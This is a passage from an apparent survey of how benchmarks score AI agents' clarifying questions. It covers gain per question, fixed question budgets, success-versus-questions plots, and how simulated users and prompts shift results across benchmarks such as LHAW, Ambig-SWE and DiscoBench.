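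Gulati and colleagues then let three models decide whether and when to ask in 300 sessions on those office tasks. The prompt warned that critical information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers conclude that no model asks at the best time, but they judge this largely by curves that show their clearest pattern on the tool tasks. On the office tasks, supplying the goal made no reliable difference at any point. They also call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, although every task in these sessions lacked some information. By the usual labels, its more obvious fault was under-asking, since it asked nothing in the other 48% of its sessions.

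An expected-utility score that measures the final result needs no separate penalty for late questions. It deducts the same amount for a question asked too late, but the agent gains less from the answer. An item-level score would count the decision to ask as equally correct at any point in the task.

### The prices hidden in other scores

One objection is that any price is arbitrary, since a benchmark maker can put a model that always asks on top by setting c at 0.02, or a model that always guesses by setting it at 0.50. F1 and accuracy seem to avoid this choice because their formulas contain no price.

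Suppose a system thinks that a request is ambiguous with probability p. A question costs c whether or not the request is ambiguous, and prevents an expected loss of wL if it is. The system should therefore ask when p is above c/(wL). Each item-level score also has a threshold for p above which asking raises the expected score, so it leads a system to behave as if questions had a particular price. For F1, this threshold is half the best F1 the system can reach, as Lipton and colleagues proved.

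| Score | Asking pays when p is above | Implied price |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50wL |
| F1, for a system that can reach 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40wL |
| F1, for a system that can reach 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25wL |
| Balanced accuracy on the invented test | 0.30 | 0.30wL |

Accuracy sets the price at half the expected harm of a guess on an ambiguous request, whether the request is about trivia or surgery. Balanced accuracy sets it at πwL, the price at which always asking and never asking tie, so both always score 0.5. This makes balanced accuracy useful for detecting skill, but there is no reason to think its price matches the burden a question places on a real user.

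The objection that a result at one price can mislead still holds. It is better to publish the average outcome and the average number of questions, so that readers can apply their own price. With the averages from Khebour and Krishnaswamy, always asking once is the best of the untrained policies at prices below about 0.17. Asking when confidence is low is best between 0.17 and 0.24, and never asking is best above that. At the researchers' price of 0.1, the best of these policies is therefore always asking once.

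## Gain per question and fixed question budgets

Publishing each system's average outcome and number of questions does not produce a ranking. Researchers have ranked systems without setting a penalty per question, either by dividing the gain from asking by the number of questions or by allowing every system the same number of questions.

### Gain per question

Pu and colleagues introduced gain per question with the LHAW benchmark. It is the improvement in success when an agent can ask questions, divided by the number of questions it asks. LHAW has 285 incomplete tasks: 100 tool tasks from MCP-Atlas, 85 office tasks from TheAgentCompany and 100 coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. In trial runs, agents completed 70 of the 285 without the missing fact. The ratio penalizes over-asking because questions on those 70 tasks add to the question count but barely improve success.

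Five models from late 2025 attempted each task three times without a user and three times with a simulated user (Claude Opus 4.5 did not attempt the coding tasks). A task counts as solved if at least one of the three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Trials with a question | Questions per such trial | Solved without a user | Gain from asking (points) | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | | | | | |
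| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 1.10 | 47.0% | 31.0 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 1.06 | 46.0% | 26.0 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 1.73 | 42.0% | 32.0 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 1.11 | 39.0% | 32.0 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 1.05 | 44.0% | 21.0 | 0.15 |
| TheAgentCompany | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | 1.30 | 31.8% | 7.1 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 1.06 | 31.7% | 4.8 | 0.24 |
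| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 1.81 | 33.8% | 6.5 | 0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 1.18 | 29.4% | 5.9 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 1.09 | 31.8% | 4.2 | 0.10 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | | | | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 1.89 | 69.0% | 4.0 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 1.18 | 69.0% | 22.0 | 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 1.00 | 79.0% | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0 | 73.0% | −1.0 | 0.00 |

Gain per question is the gain in percentage points divided by the total number of questions in the run. On MCP-Atlas, Sonnet gained 32 points with 186 questions, a ratio of 0.17. A set of 200 similar tasks would take about twice as many questions for the same point gain, which would halve the ratio. Scores are therefore comparable only within one set of tasks.

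Gemini 3 Pro has the highest ratio in the table, 0.24 on the office tasks, where it asked in 18% of trials. GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of trials and had a ratio of 0.04. By the published asking rates, GPT-5.2 asked about eight times as many questions as Gemini for a gain one third larger. Those rates would give ratios of about 0.10 and 0.016 instead of 0.24 and 0.04, still a sixfold difference. Pu and colleagues conclude that models that ask selectively get more from each question. But GPT-5.2 solved more of the tasks, 40.3% against 36.5%.

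The gains on the office tasks are also small, about four tasks for Gemini and five or six for GPT-5.2. Differences of that size can arise even when a model asks no questions. On the coding tasks, Gemini 3 Flash asked none, yet the average share of checkpoints it passed was 7 points higher in the runs where it could have asked. Its gain per question there is −1/0, which is undefined, but the published table lists it as 0.00. The table also lists 0.00 for Sonnet, which asked 33 questions and gained nothing.

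The invented test shows more clearly how the ratio treats under-asking. If guesses on ambiguous requests are again wrong half the time, each needed question adds half a correct answer on average.

| Agent | Questions | Extra correct answers | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant asker | 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| Constant guesser | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Coin-flipper | 50 | 7.5 | 0.15 |
| Selective agent | 31 | 12 | 0.39 |
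| Agent that asks 8 needed questions | 8 | 4 | 0.50 |

The agent that asks eight questions scores higher than the selective agent, even though it guesses on 22 of the 30 ambiguous requests and the selective agent guesses on only six. An agent that asked one needed question and no others would also score 0.50, as would a perfect agent that asked all 30.

The ratio is the penalty per question at which a system's own policy would score the same as never asking. Readers can use it to judge whether the system's questions were worthwhile overall, but not whether it should have asked more.

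### What the extra questions bought

Deciding whether a system should ask more requires an estimate of the marginal gain, which is the improvement from the additional questions alone. An experiment by Pu and colleagues allows a rough estimate. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MCP-Atlas with four versions of its instructions, three of which described the user. In one, the user was very busy and the agent was to interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. In another, the user was sitting with the agent, waiting to answer questions. The gains here are in the average share of checkpoints passed, which was 39.3% without a user.

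| Description of the user | Questions | Gain (points) | Average gain per question | Gain per extra question, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 | 0.135 | |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 | 0.125 | 0.106 |
| Working on other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 | 0.099 | 0.009 |
| Waiting supervisor | 266 | 25.6 | 0.096 | 0.072 |

The agent asked 142 more questions with the supervisor than with the executive and gained 8.9 more points, or 0.063 points per extra question. That is less than half the average gain per question with the executive. The individual steps are too small to trust, but the last 80 questions together added only 2.3 points.

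These figures can be converted to completed tasks and compared with a penalty per question. The experiment had 300 attempts, so one percentage point equals three completed tasks. Each question added an average of 0.40 completed tasks with the executive and 0.29 with the supervisor, but the 142 extra questions with the supervisor added only 0.19 each. At a penalty of 0.25 tasks per question, both policies score higher than never asking, and the executive's scores highest. At a penalty of 0.10, the supervisor's scores highest, despite its lower average gain per question.

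The agent adjusted sensibly to the descriptions. It asked 0.99 times per trial when a supervisor was waiting and the task was one that agents always failed without the missing fact, and 0.22 times when the user was a busy executive and the task didn't need the fact. But Pu and colleagues didn't specify how much the user's time was worth, so the experiment can't show how many questions the agent should have asked.

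### Judged rates of over- and under-clarification

Pu and colleagues also had a language model look for faults in the questions. It flagged over-clarification when an agent repeated itself, asked about something the task already stated, or asked many questions for little improvement. It flagged under-clarification when an agent started work before asking about critical gaps, asked too little, or relied on assumptions. According to their summary, these results come from MCP-Atlas, with 300 trials per model.

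| Model | Trials with a question | Over-clarification | Under-clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 188 | 15% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 167 | 22% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 132 | 8% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153 | 12% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 | 280 | 38% | 21% |

The percentages cover only trials in which the agent asked something, so an agent that always guessed would have no under-clarification rate. Gemini 3 Flash asked nothing in 168 trials and GPT-5.2 asked nothing in 20, and none of these count as under-clarification. Agents consistently failed half of the MCP-Atlas tasks, or 150 trials, without the missing fact. Flash must have asked nothing in at least 18 of those trials, and probably in many more. The gap between 31% and 21% therefore understates how much more often Flash under-asks.

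For MCP-Atlas, the counts also imply lower asking rates than the main table gives, such as 56% instead of 73% for Sonnet. The higher figures may be the share of tasks on which a model asked in at least one of its three trials.

### Asking on a fixed share of requests

A benchmark can remove the advantage of asking rarely by fixing the number of questions. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) has the tested system rate how much a question would help with each request. The b% of requests with the highest ratings get a question, and the system answers the rest directly. The score is the accuracy on all requests, or the gain in accuracy as a share of the gain from asking about every request. GPT-3.5 writes the questions and the user's replies from a list of the request's possible readings, so the score doesn't depend on how well the tested system words its questions.

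On the invented test, asking about every request adds 15 correct answers. With a budget of 10%, or ten questions, choosing requests at random uses about three questions on ambiguous requests and adds 1.5 correct answers, or 10% of the full gain. A perfect ranking uses all ten on ambiguous requests and adds five correct answers, or 33% of the full gain. At a budget of 30%, a perfect ranking achieves the full gain and random choice achieves 30% of it.

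Neither the constant asker nor the constant guesser can rank requests, because each gives every request the same number. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which uses a fixed budget to choose which AI answers to review, breaks ties at random. Under that rule, both policies score the same as random choice on average, because the budget fixes how many questions each one asks. But if a benchmark broke ties by file order and the ambiguous requests came first in the file, both policies would look perfect.

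### Intent simulation

To produce the ranking, Zhang and Choi propose Intent-Sim, the method that Dutta and colleagues later tried with GPT-5.4. It has four steps:

1. The model writes the clarifying question it would ask about the request.
2. It samples ten replies that a user might give.
3. A second model groups replies that mean the same thing.
4. The share of replies in each group serves as the probability p of that reading, and the request's score is the entropy, −Σ p log p.

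Entropy is zero when all the replies agree and highest when they are evenly spread. In one example, the model has to translate "There, on the trunk" into French. It asks what kind of trunk the user means, and 60% of the simulated replies describe the back of a car and 40% a storage chest, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. For a question about how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, 80% of the replies refer to awards won and 20% to nominations, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. If the model could ask only one question, the method would select the one about the trunk.

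A simpler method, sample entropy, measures how much the model's answers to the request vary. But answers can vary either because the request is ambiguous or because the model doesn't know the facts, and asking the user won't fix the second problem. Intent-Sim is meant to separate the two causes by using only what the user might mean.

The table shows what percentage of the full gain each method captured. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

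| Task and model | Intent-Sim at 10% / 20% / 30% | Sample entropy at 10% / 20% / 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, GPT-3 | 13 / 21 / 24 | 11 / 19 / 30 |
| NLI, Llama 2 7B | 24 / 24 / 15 | 21 / 22 / 19 |
| NLI, Llama 2 13B | 14 / 23 / 32 | 8 / 24 / 27 |
| Trivia, GPT-3 | 17 / 29 / 49 | 17 / 29 / 49 |
| Trivia, Llama 2 7B | 6 / 19 / 26 | 13 / 19 / 36 |
| Trivia, Llama 2 13B | 11 / 17 / 37 | 6 / 14 / 28 |
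| Random choice | 10 / 20 / 30 | 10 / 20 / 30 |

Intent-Sim beat random choice in 12 of the 18 cases. Its average share of the gain was 14% at the smallest budget, 22% at the middle one and 31% at the largest, where random choice would get 30%. The abstract of the first version (2023) said that Intent-Sim doubled the gain of random choice at a budget of 10%. That holds for only one of the six combinations, and the published abstract omits the claim.

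The absolute differences are small as well. GPT-3 gains roughly five points of accuracy on the trivia questions when it asks for clarification on every one. With about 148 clarifying questions, Intent-Sim added around 12 correct answers out of 1,482, compared with about 7 when the questions to clarify were chosen at random. These are old models, and newer ones may simulate users better.

Ties in the entropy estimates plausibly explain the drop at larger budgets. In the 2023 version, Zhang and Choi point out that ten samples give a coarse estimate, so many requests end up with the same entropy, especially when it is low. Once the budget has covered the clearly ambiguous requests, the method is choosing among requests with the same estimated entropy.

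### Which reading the user meant

The value of a question also depends on how the benchmark chooses the reading that counts as correct. Zhang and Choi compare two versions. In the sampled version, the intended reading of a trivia question is the one that matches the answer in the original dataset, so common readings come up more often. In the uniform version, every listed reading counts equally, which penalizes guessing, as in the benchmark by Dutta and colleagues.

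With the sampled readings, GPT-3 answered 51.8% of the ambiguous trivia questions correctly without asking for clarification, and asking added 10.0 points. With the uniform readings, it answered 22.7% correctly without asking, and asking added 18.1 points. The gain from asking nearly doubled even though the model and the trivia questions were the same.

The sampled version is better for estimating how often an assistant should ask, but it is only an approximation because the original answers came from annotators, not from the people who typed the questions. Zhang and Choi keep the uniform version to check that a system can also serve users with unusual intentions. The budget results use sampled readings for trivia and NLI, and uniform readings for the translation sentences, which were written to be highly ambiguous.

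### What a fixed budget leaves untested

Under a fixed budget, the system doesn't choose how often to ask. Like AUROC, the score depends only on how the system ranks the requests, so two systems with the same ranking get the same score even if one would hardly ever ask and the other would almost always ask.

A large budget also forces needless questions. On the invented test, a budget of 50% makes even a perfect ranking ask about 20 clear requests. *Controlled Acquisition and Abstention in Three-Channel Score Conflicts* (2026) shows the effect on simulated data, where a learned rule for choosing which cases to query beat random choice at budgets of 10% and 25%, but at 50% and 64% it did worse than making no queries. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) proves the same for a similar selection problem. Once the budget exceeds the number of inputs that don't lose value, filling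 it with the top-ranked inputs means including some that do, and avoiding them requires a separate decision to abstain.

If the budget were a maximum, a system could stop before using all its questions, but the constant guesser could also go back to asking none. The benchmark would then have to report how many questions each system asked.

Ranking also requires seeing all the requests before asking about any of them, but an assistant gets requests one at a time and has to decide whether to ask about each one before seeing the rest.

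Some benchmarks fix the number of questions per request instead. *Clarify-Then-Search* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models ask exactly one, two or three questions about each of 518 vague search queries. GPT-5.2 scored highest with one question and ERNIE-4.5-Turbo-128K scored highest with three, so a test at either budget alone would have given a misleading ranking. Because every model has to ask about every query, this design measures what models ask but not when they ask.

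### Success against questions

Plotting each system's success against the number of questions it asks avoids having to choose a single budget. *PACT* (2026), on robots that assist people, uses such a plot to compare methods by how often they ask. With questions on the horizontal axis, the best systems are in the upper left, where success is high and questions are few. One system dominates another if it succeeds more often and asks less, and it then ranks higher whatever the penalty per question.

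The LHAW coding tasks contain examples of both dominance and its absence. Multiplying the two asking columns gives the questions per attempt.

| Model | Questions per attempt | Solved with a user available |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.23 | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.96 | 91% |

Sonnet dominates Gemini 3 Pro on the plot, but Gemini has the higher gain per question (0.06 against 0.00). Gain per question doesn't account for how well each model performs without asking questions, and Sonnet was already better at programming under that condition. The plot therefore shows which system to use, but it doesn't isolate how good each one is at asking questions.

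GPT-5.2 solved 12 more of the 100 tasks than Sonnet, but it asked about 254 more questions over the three attempts at each task, or about 21 per extra task solved. It is the better choice only for users who would answer that many questions to get one more task done.

The plot also has a natural baseline, the straight line between the constant guesser and the constant asker, where policies that ask at random fall. On the invented test, the constant guesser gets 85 answers right with no questions, and the constant asker gets 100 right with 100 questions. At 31 questions, the line is at 89.65 correct answers. The selective agent gets 97, which is 7.35 above the line. The agent with eight needed questions is only 2.8 above it, so the two agents rank in the opposite order from their ranking by gain per question. Both constant policies score zero. When every guess and every question is equally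 good, as here, height above the line gives the same ranking as balanced accuracy.

In *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, Rajput and Vogelstein (2026) used the plot to compare versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model. They trained it to solve incomplete programming problems while keeping its average number of questions under a limit. Success is the average share of tests that the code passes. The rows for trained versions show the better of two runs.

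| Version | Questions per problem | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.856 | 0.690 |
| Trained, limit 0.5 | 0.453 | 0.719 |
| Trained, limit 0.75 | 0.782 | 0.761 |
| Trained, limit 1.0 | 0.859 | 0.778 |

The version with a limit of 0.75 dominated the untrained model in both runs. With a limit of 0.5, the model asked about half as many questions and scored above the untrained model in one run and slightly below it in the other. The version with a limit of 1.0 missed dominance by 0.003 questions per problem, so a strict definition of dominance can exclude an obvious improvement. Training also improved the code, so better questions don't explain all of the gains. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects.

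Rajput and Vogelstein also report diminishing returns, because success rose more between the first two limits than between the last two. But the first step added about four times as many questions, so success rose less per extra question in the first step (0.13) than in the second (0.22). Two runs at the same limit could differ by almost 0.04, so the shape of the curve between these points is uncertain. Raising the limit above 1.0 brought no further gain.

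Success can also fall as the question limit rises. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, raised the maximum number of questions in simulated customer-service tasks. Success rose from about 15% to over 21%, then leveled off or fell, which they attribute to irrelevant exchanges distracting the agent. The fall was clearest on the airline tasks, but there are only 50 of those, so each one accounts for two percentage points of the success rate. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found a plateau on software tasks, where agents that asked more questions also asked a larger share that the user couldn't answer.

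## How simulated users and prompts shift the score

The value of a question depends on the reply, and a benchmark's makers decide what the simulated user may reveal. They also write the instructions that tell the tested system whether anyone is available to answer questions. Either choice can raise the ranking of a system that always asks or always guesses, even when the scoring formula stays the same.

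### What the simulated user replies

The strictest simulated users supply the missing fact and nothing else. In ClarEval, Li and colleagues store each answer under its topic, so an agent that asks about the order of a list gets the reply "Sort it descending." An agent that asks "Could you tell me more?" should get nothing. The instructions in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describe the user as lazy and allow at most one hidden piece of information per turn. The user in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) is less strict and answers "which city and what occasion?" with both facts at once.

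Some simulated users volunteer facts that the model didn't ask for. This helps a model that always asks if the facts come in reply to a vague question, and it helps a model that always guesses if they come in the opening message, because the request is then already complete when the model answers.

When a question doesn't uncover a preference, many simulated users leave the decision to the agent. Dutta and colleagues' simulated user replies, "Please proceed with your best judgment." An agent that always asks loses only a turn this way and may even benefit. The user in that benchmark accepts any reasonable choice on points outside the preference set, so the agent learns from the reply which points don't matter.

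A fixed refusal, such as HiL-Bench's "irrelevant question", also gives the agent no help with the task, which matters more when turns are limited. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a test of coding agents, gives its simulated user the stock reply "I don't have that information" and allows only three exchanges, so one wasted message uses a third of them.

Refusals can also depend on how the agent words its question. One persona in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) is an amateur who answers only very simple and general questions and otherwise says "I don't know". HiL-Bench's judge rejects general questions, so an agent tuned to one could do badly with the other.

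### A user who tells everything

Suppose each of the 30 ambiguous requests in the invented test lacks four facts that no agent could guess. A vague constant asker asks "Could you tell me more?" once on every request and then answers. The selective agent asks about one specific fact at a time on 24 of the ambiguous requests, and asks one needless question on 7 of the clear ones. A strict simulated user answers only specific questions, while an open one reveals all four facts when asked any question about an ambiguous request.

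| Agent | Strict user: questions | Strict user: correct | Open user: questions | Open user: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guesser | 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Vague constant asker | 100 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Selective agent | 103 | 94 | 31 | 94 |

The vague asker does no better than the constant guesser with the strict user. With the open user, it gets everything right and overtakes the selective agent, even though it never reads the requests. Its gain per question rises from 0 to 0.30. If a correct answer is worth 1, it stays ahead of the selective agent as long as the penalty per question is below 6/69, or about 0.09.

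A question-level score may not prevent this. If the benchmark counts a question as relevant whenever it brings out a missing fact, the vague asker has a precision of 0.30, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.46, the same as the constant asker's item-level F1 on this test.

The simulated user doesn't have to be this open every time for the vague asker to match the selective agent. If the user discloses everything after a vague question with probability d, the vague asker gets 70 + 30d of the 100 requests right, so the two tie at d = 0.8. Limiting each reply to one fact helps, but if each vague question still gets a fact, an agent that asks four times on every request gets all 100 right with 400 questions. It would then score below the selective agent only if the benchmark penalized questions or the user ignored vague ones.

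### How often simulated users say too much

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured how well language models keep to the user's role in τ-bench, a family of simulated customer-service tasks. It used GPT-5.5 as the agent throughout and tested seven models as the customer on 375 tasks. Each customer model had instructions to wait until the agent asked for information, but giving it too early was still the most common violation. One customer opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002," so the agent had no reason to ask for a name or phone number.

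The agent's average reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on which model played the customer. GPT-5.4-mini accounts for half of that range, and the other six models fall between 0.720 and 0.796. Early disclosure hardly affected success, since the agent's pass rate was only about four points lower on average when it happened. But among successful conversations, the agent asked 0.26 fewer questions when the customer disclosed too much. A benchmark that reports only success would not show this difference, and one that counts questions would give the agent a different score for the same ability. A language model both wrote and applied the criteria behind the violation counts, and one of the researchers did a small check.

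People disclose less information at a time than simulated users do. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulated customers. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Simulated customers often gave a name, an email address and an order number in one message, where a person might write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

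Zhou and colleagues suggest that this early disclosure is one reason for the higher success rates. Jain and Sandhu found only a small effect, which makes that less certain. The simulated customers were also more polite and less likely to push back. UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, gave nearly twice as many identifiers per message as people did, yet the agent succeeded less often with it than with people. The human participants were also playing a role, so real customers may differ from both groups.

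Prompting a simulated user to act more like a person can make it less realistic overall. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings, some of its habits became more human, but its similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index.

Some researchers check whether their simulated user rewards broad questions. In an audit for *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), the user revealed at least two hidden details in 31% of its replies to one trained assistant and 20% of its replies to another. The paper concludes that the assistants mostly got these details by asking, because the user rarely volunteered any. But it counts a detail as asked for even if the question named only the general topic, and an agent would use broad questions like that to exploit a user that reveals too much.

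*LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark for legal advice, checks this more directly. The researchers generated 288 replies from the simulated client across 72 cases, including replies to messages that only mentioned a legal topic. These messages rarely drew out hidden facts, which suggests that a model would gain little on this benchmark by constantly asking vague questions.

### Invented replies

A simulated user that makes things up has the opposite effect, because it lowers the value of good questions. One customer in Jain and Sandhu's experiment claimed to be turning off Airplane Mode but never did. Another said a picture message had been sent, although the last check had shown a failure. *ToolTurns* (2026) addresses part of this problem by forbidding the user to attribute names, numbers or dates to the assistant unless they appeared in the dialogue.

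Leading questions carry a similar risk. The rubric in *ARGUS* (2026) fails a simulated user that says "yes" when the agent suggests the wrong email address. If the user did this, an agent that checked its guess would end up with the same wrong address as one that guessed silently, and would also have used a question.

False replies can even teach an agent not to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards an agent in training according to how much the user's answer helps. In a check of eight ambiguous cases, replies from a simulated user with 7 billion parameters matched the user's intent in all eight, while replies from one with 3 billion did so in only one. With the smaller model as the user, the agent asked about noticeably fewer ambiguous requests. Eight cases are too few to establish an error rate, but the drop in asking is what one would expect if good questions often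 get useless replies.

### Ambig-SWE and the strength of the prompt

Prompts shift the balance between asking and proceeding before the user has said anything. In LHAW, descriptions of a busy executive and a waiting supervisor had this effect. The experiment included no complete requests, so it couldn't measure how many needless questions a prompt that encouraged asking more would cause.

Ambig-SWE measures both over-asking and under-asking, using the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified, a public test whose issues have complete descriptions. GPT-4o wrote a summary of each issue that was meant to be too vague for an agent to solve the issue. The agent received either the full issue or the summary, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues recorded whether it asked anything in its first three turns.

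The experiment used three prompts. The neutral one told the agent to ask if anything was unclear and otherwise to go ahead. The moderate one told it to check carefully for missing details and not to hesitate to ask. The strong one told the agent that its success depended on having all the details, and that it should skip questions only when "100% certain". Each cell in the table below gives the over-asking rate on full issues, then the under-asking rate on summaries.

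| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong | Judgment accuracy (neutral, moderate, strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% / 44% | 10% / 42% | 3% / 18% | 0.74, 0.74, 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% / 81% | 24% / 9% | 36% / 10% | 0.60, 0.84, 0.76 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% / 97% | 2% / 90% | 6% / 66% | 0.54, 0.57, 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30% / 31% | 8% / 83% | 4% / 94% | 0.69, 0.57, 0.51 |
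| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% / 57% | 95% / 9% | 93% / 6% | 0.48, 0.47, 0.52 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |

These models date from 2024 to mid-2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems, but they do show how much a prompt can affect results. DeepSeek-V2 has the second-best accuracy with the neutral prompt and the second-worst with the strong one, because it asked less often when the prompt more strongly encouraged asking. Claude Sonnet 4 is the only model that made fewer errors of both kinds with the strong prompt than with the neutral one.

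A prompt can raise a model's score without improving its judgment, as Llama's results show. If half the issues are summaries, Llama's item-level F1 is 0.46 with the neutral prompt and 0.66 with the strong one, almost the 0.67 that a model would get by always asking. Its accuracy stays near one half because it asks about nearly everything. Haiku distinguishes the two kinds of issue better under the strong prompt but has an F1 of only 0.49.

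Qwen 3 Coder can behave like a constant guesser or a constant asker, depending on its instructions. It never asked a question under any of the three prompts. In a separate experiment, the model was told that the user had hidden details and that it should ask for them, and it asked 6.02 questions per issue, more than any other model.

Two features of the test limit what we can conclude from the error rates. The three-turn window favours agents that ask immediately, so a sensible question on the tenth turn would count as under-asking. Vijayvargiya and colleagues report that the Claude Sonnet models tend to explore the code first and then ask only about what they couldn't find. The summaries are also easy to recognize because they contain, on average, only about 18% of the words in the full issue.

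When models had to ask questions, the simulated user also knew which files needed changing, and few people who report a bug would know that. Sonnet 3.5 obtained this information on only 9% of issues. It solved 60% of those and 38% of the others. The 9% may have been easier issues, but a simulated user who knows this much probably makes asking look more useful than it would be in practice.

### DiscoBench with and without a hint

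*When Search Agents Should Ask* introduces DiscoBench, which has 211 search tasks, mostly in Chinese, with 463 ambiguous points. An error at one step can send the agent after the wrong person or product in the next. One task involves a city on a list of the top three beer festivals, which could be Munich if the list covers the world or Harbin if it covers only China. If the agent asks, the user recalls that the city's nickname is "Ice City", which identifies it as Harbin.

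The benchmark reports accuracy and F1 for detecting ambiguity, the share of questions that targeted the real ambiguity, and the share that also led to a correct step. It measures overhead by counting questions, tool calls and tokens.

The researchers ran the agents with two prompts. The neutral prompt provides a tool for asking and says to use it if searching can't settle the answer. The other prompt says that most questions deliberately replace names with vague descriptions, that the user will release the distinguishing facts only on request, and that even a correct guess counts as missing the ambiguity. The table gives the results for five of the models and the average for all ten that had valid results under both prompts.

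| Model | Tasks correct, neutral → hint | Detection F1, neutral → hint | Questions per task, neutral → hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 43.1% → 50.2% | 61.9% → 73.9% | 0.84 → 1.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% → 53.1% | 64.5% → 75.6% | 0.81 → 1.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.8% → 38.9% | 48.9% → 68.9% | 0.58 → 1.05 |
| GLM-5.1 | 28.4% → 38.4% | 44.2% → 69.8% | 0.49 → 1.19 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 12.3% → 14.6% | 16.0% → 51.8% | 0.07 → 0.42 |
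| Average of ten models | 28.6% → 33.7% | 45.3% → 64.9% | 0.55 → 1.05 |

The hint nearly doubled the number of questions. About 90% of questions targeted a real ambiguity under either prompt, so these agents didn't start asking indiscriminately, as Llama did in Ambig-SWE. Finished tasks improved less, with roughly one more correct task for every ten extra questions. Opus asked almost twice as often and detected far more ambiguities, but finished slightly fewer tasks. Doubao's input tokens rose from 1.25 million to 2.34 million, while Gemini's fell slightly.

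The published figures imply that a little over half of the steps the agents reached were ambiguous, so a policy that asked a perfectly aimed question at every step would have a detection F1 of about 0.70. No model scored that high with the neutral prompt, and even with the hint, the best agents scored not far above it.

The simulated user's rules also favour asking. A wrong answer at any step ends the task, whereas Dutta and colleagues' simulated user corrects a wrong guess and lets the agent continue. On ambiguous steps, agents that guessed after at most three searches were right 56.5% of the time, and agents that searched and then asked were right 93.4% of the time. If those rates applied independently to a task with three ambiguous steps, an agent would get all three right 18% of the time by guessing and 81% of the time by searching and then asking.

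A needless question affects the detection scores but not task accuracy. If the step is clear, the simulated user is instructed to reply "There should be no ambiguity in this step". This tells the agent that the step is labelled unambiguous, and the agent can then answer as it would have without asking.

The paper also reports that agents were right only 51.9% of the time when they guessed after more than three searches, and concludes that searching repeatedly instead of asking often works worse than guessing directly. That may be true, but agents probably search longest on the hardest steps, so the comparison doesn't show that the extra searching made their guesses less accurate.

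### ProactiveBench and meaningless requests

A high asking rate may have nothing to do with the request. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models that interpret images. In one task, the model must identify an object hidden by blocks. It can choose one of four object names, say that it doesn't know, or request help, for example by asking the user to move the blocks. A request for help brings a new image. The researchers removed items that the models often guessed from the first image, which left few, if any, items where help is unnecessary.

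Some models requested help much more often than others. To find out why, the researchers replaced the useful requests with meaningless ones from other tasks, such as rewinding the video when the image was a sketch. LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna chose useful requests 37% of the time and meaningless ones 49% of the time. Two other models that had often asked for help also kept choosing the meaningless requests. Three models that had seldom asked chose meaningless requests 60%, 86% and 90% less often than useful ones.

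The models that looked most proactive were therefore mostly avoiding "I don't know". A raw asking rate can reflect a readiness to choose any available option, and the control detects this with little extra work. The six models are small and fairly old, but the same check would work for any benchmark that offers a list of possible questions. Benchmark designers could swap in questions from other items and see whether the asking rate falls.

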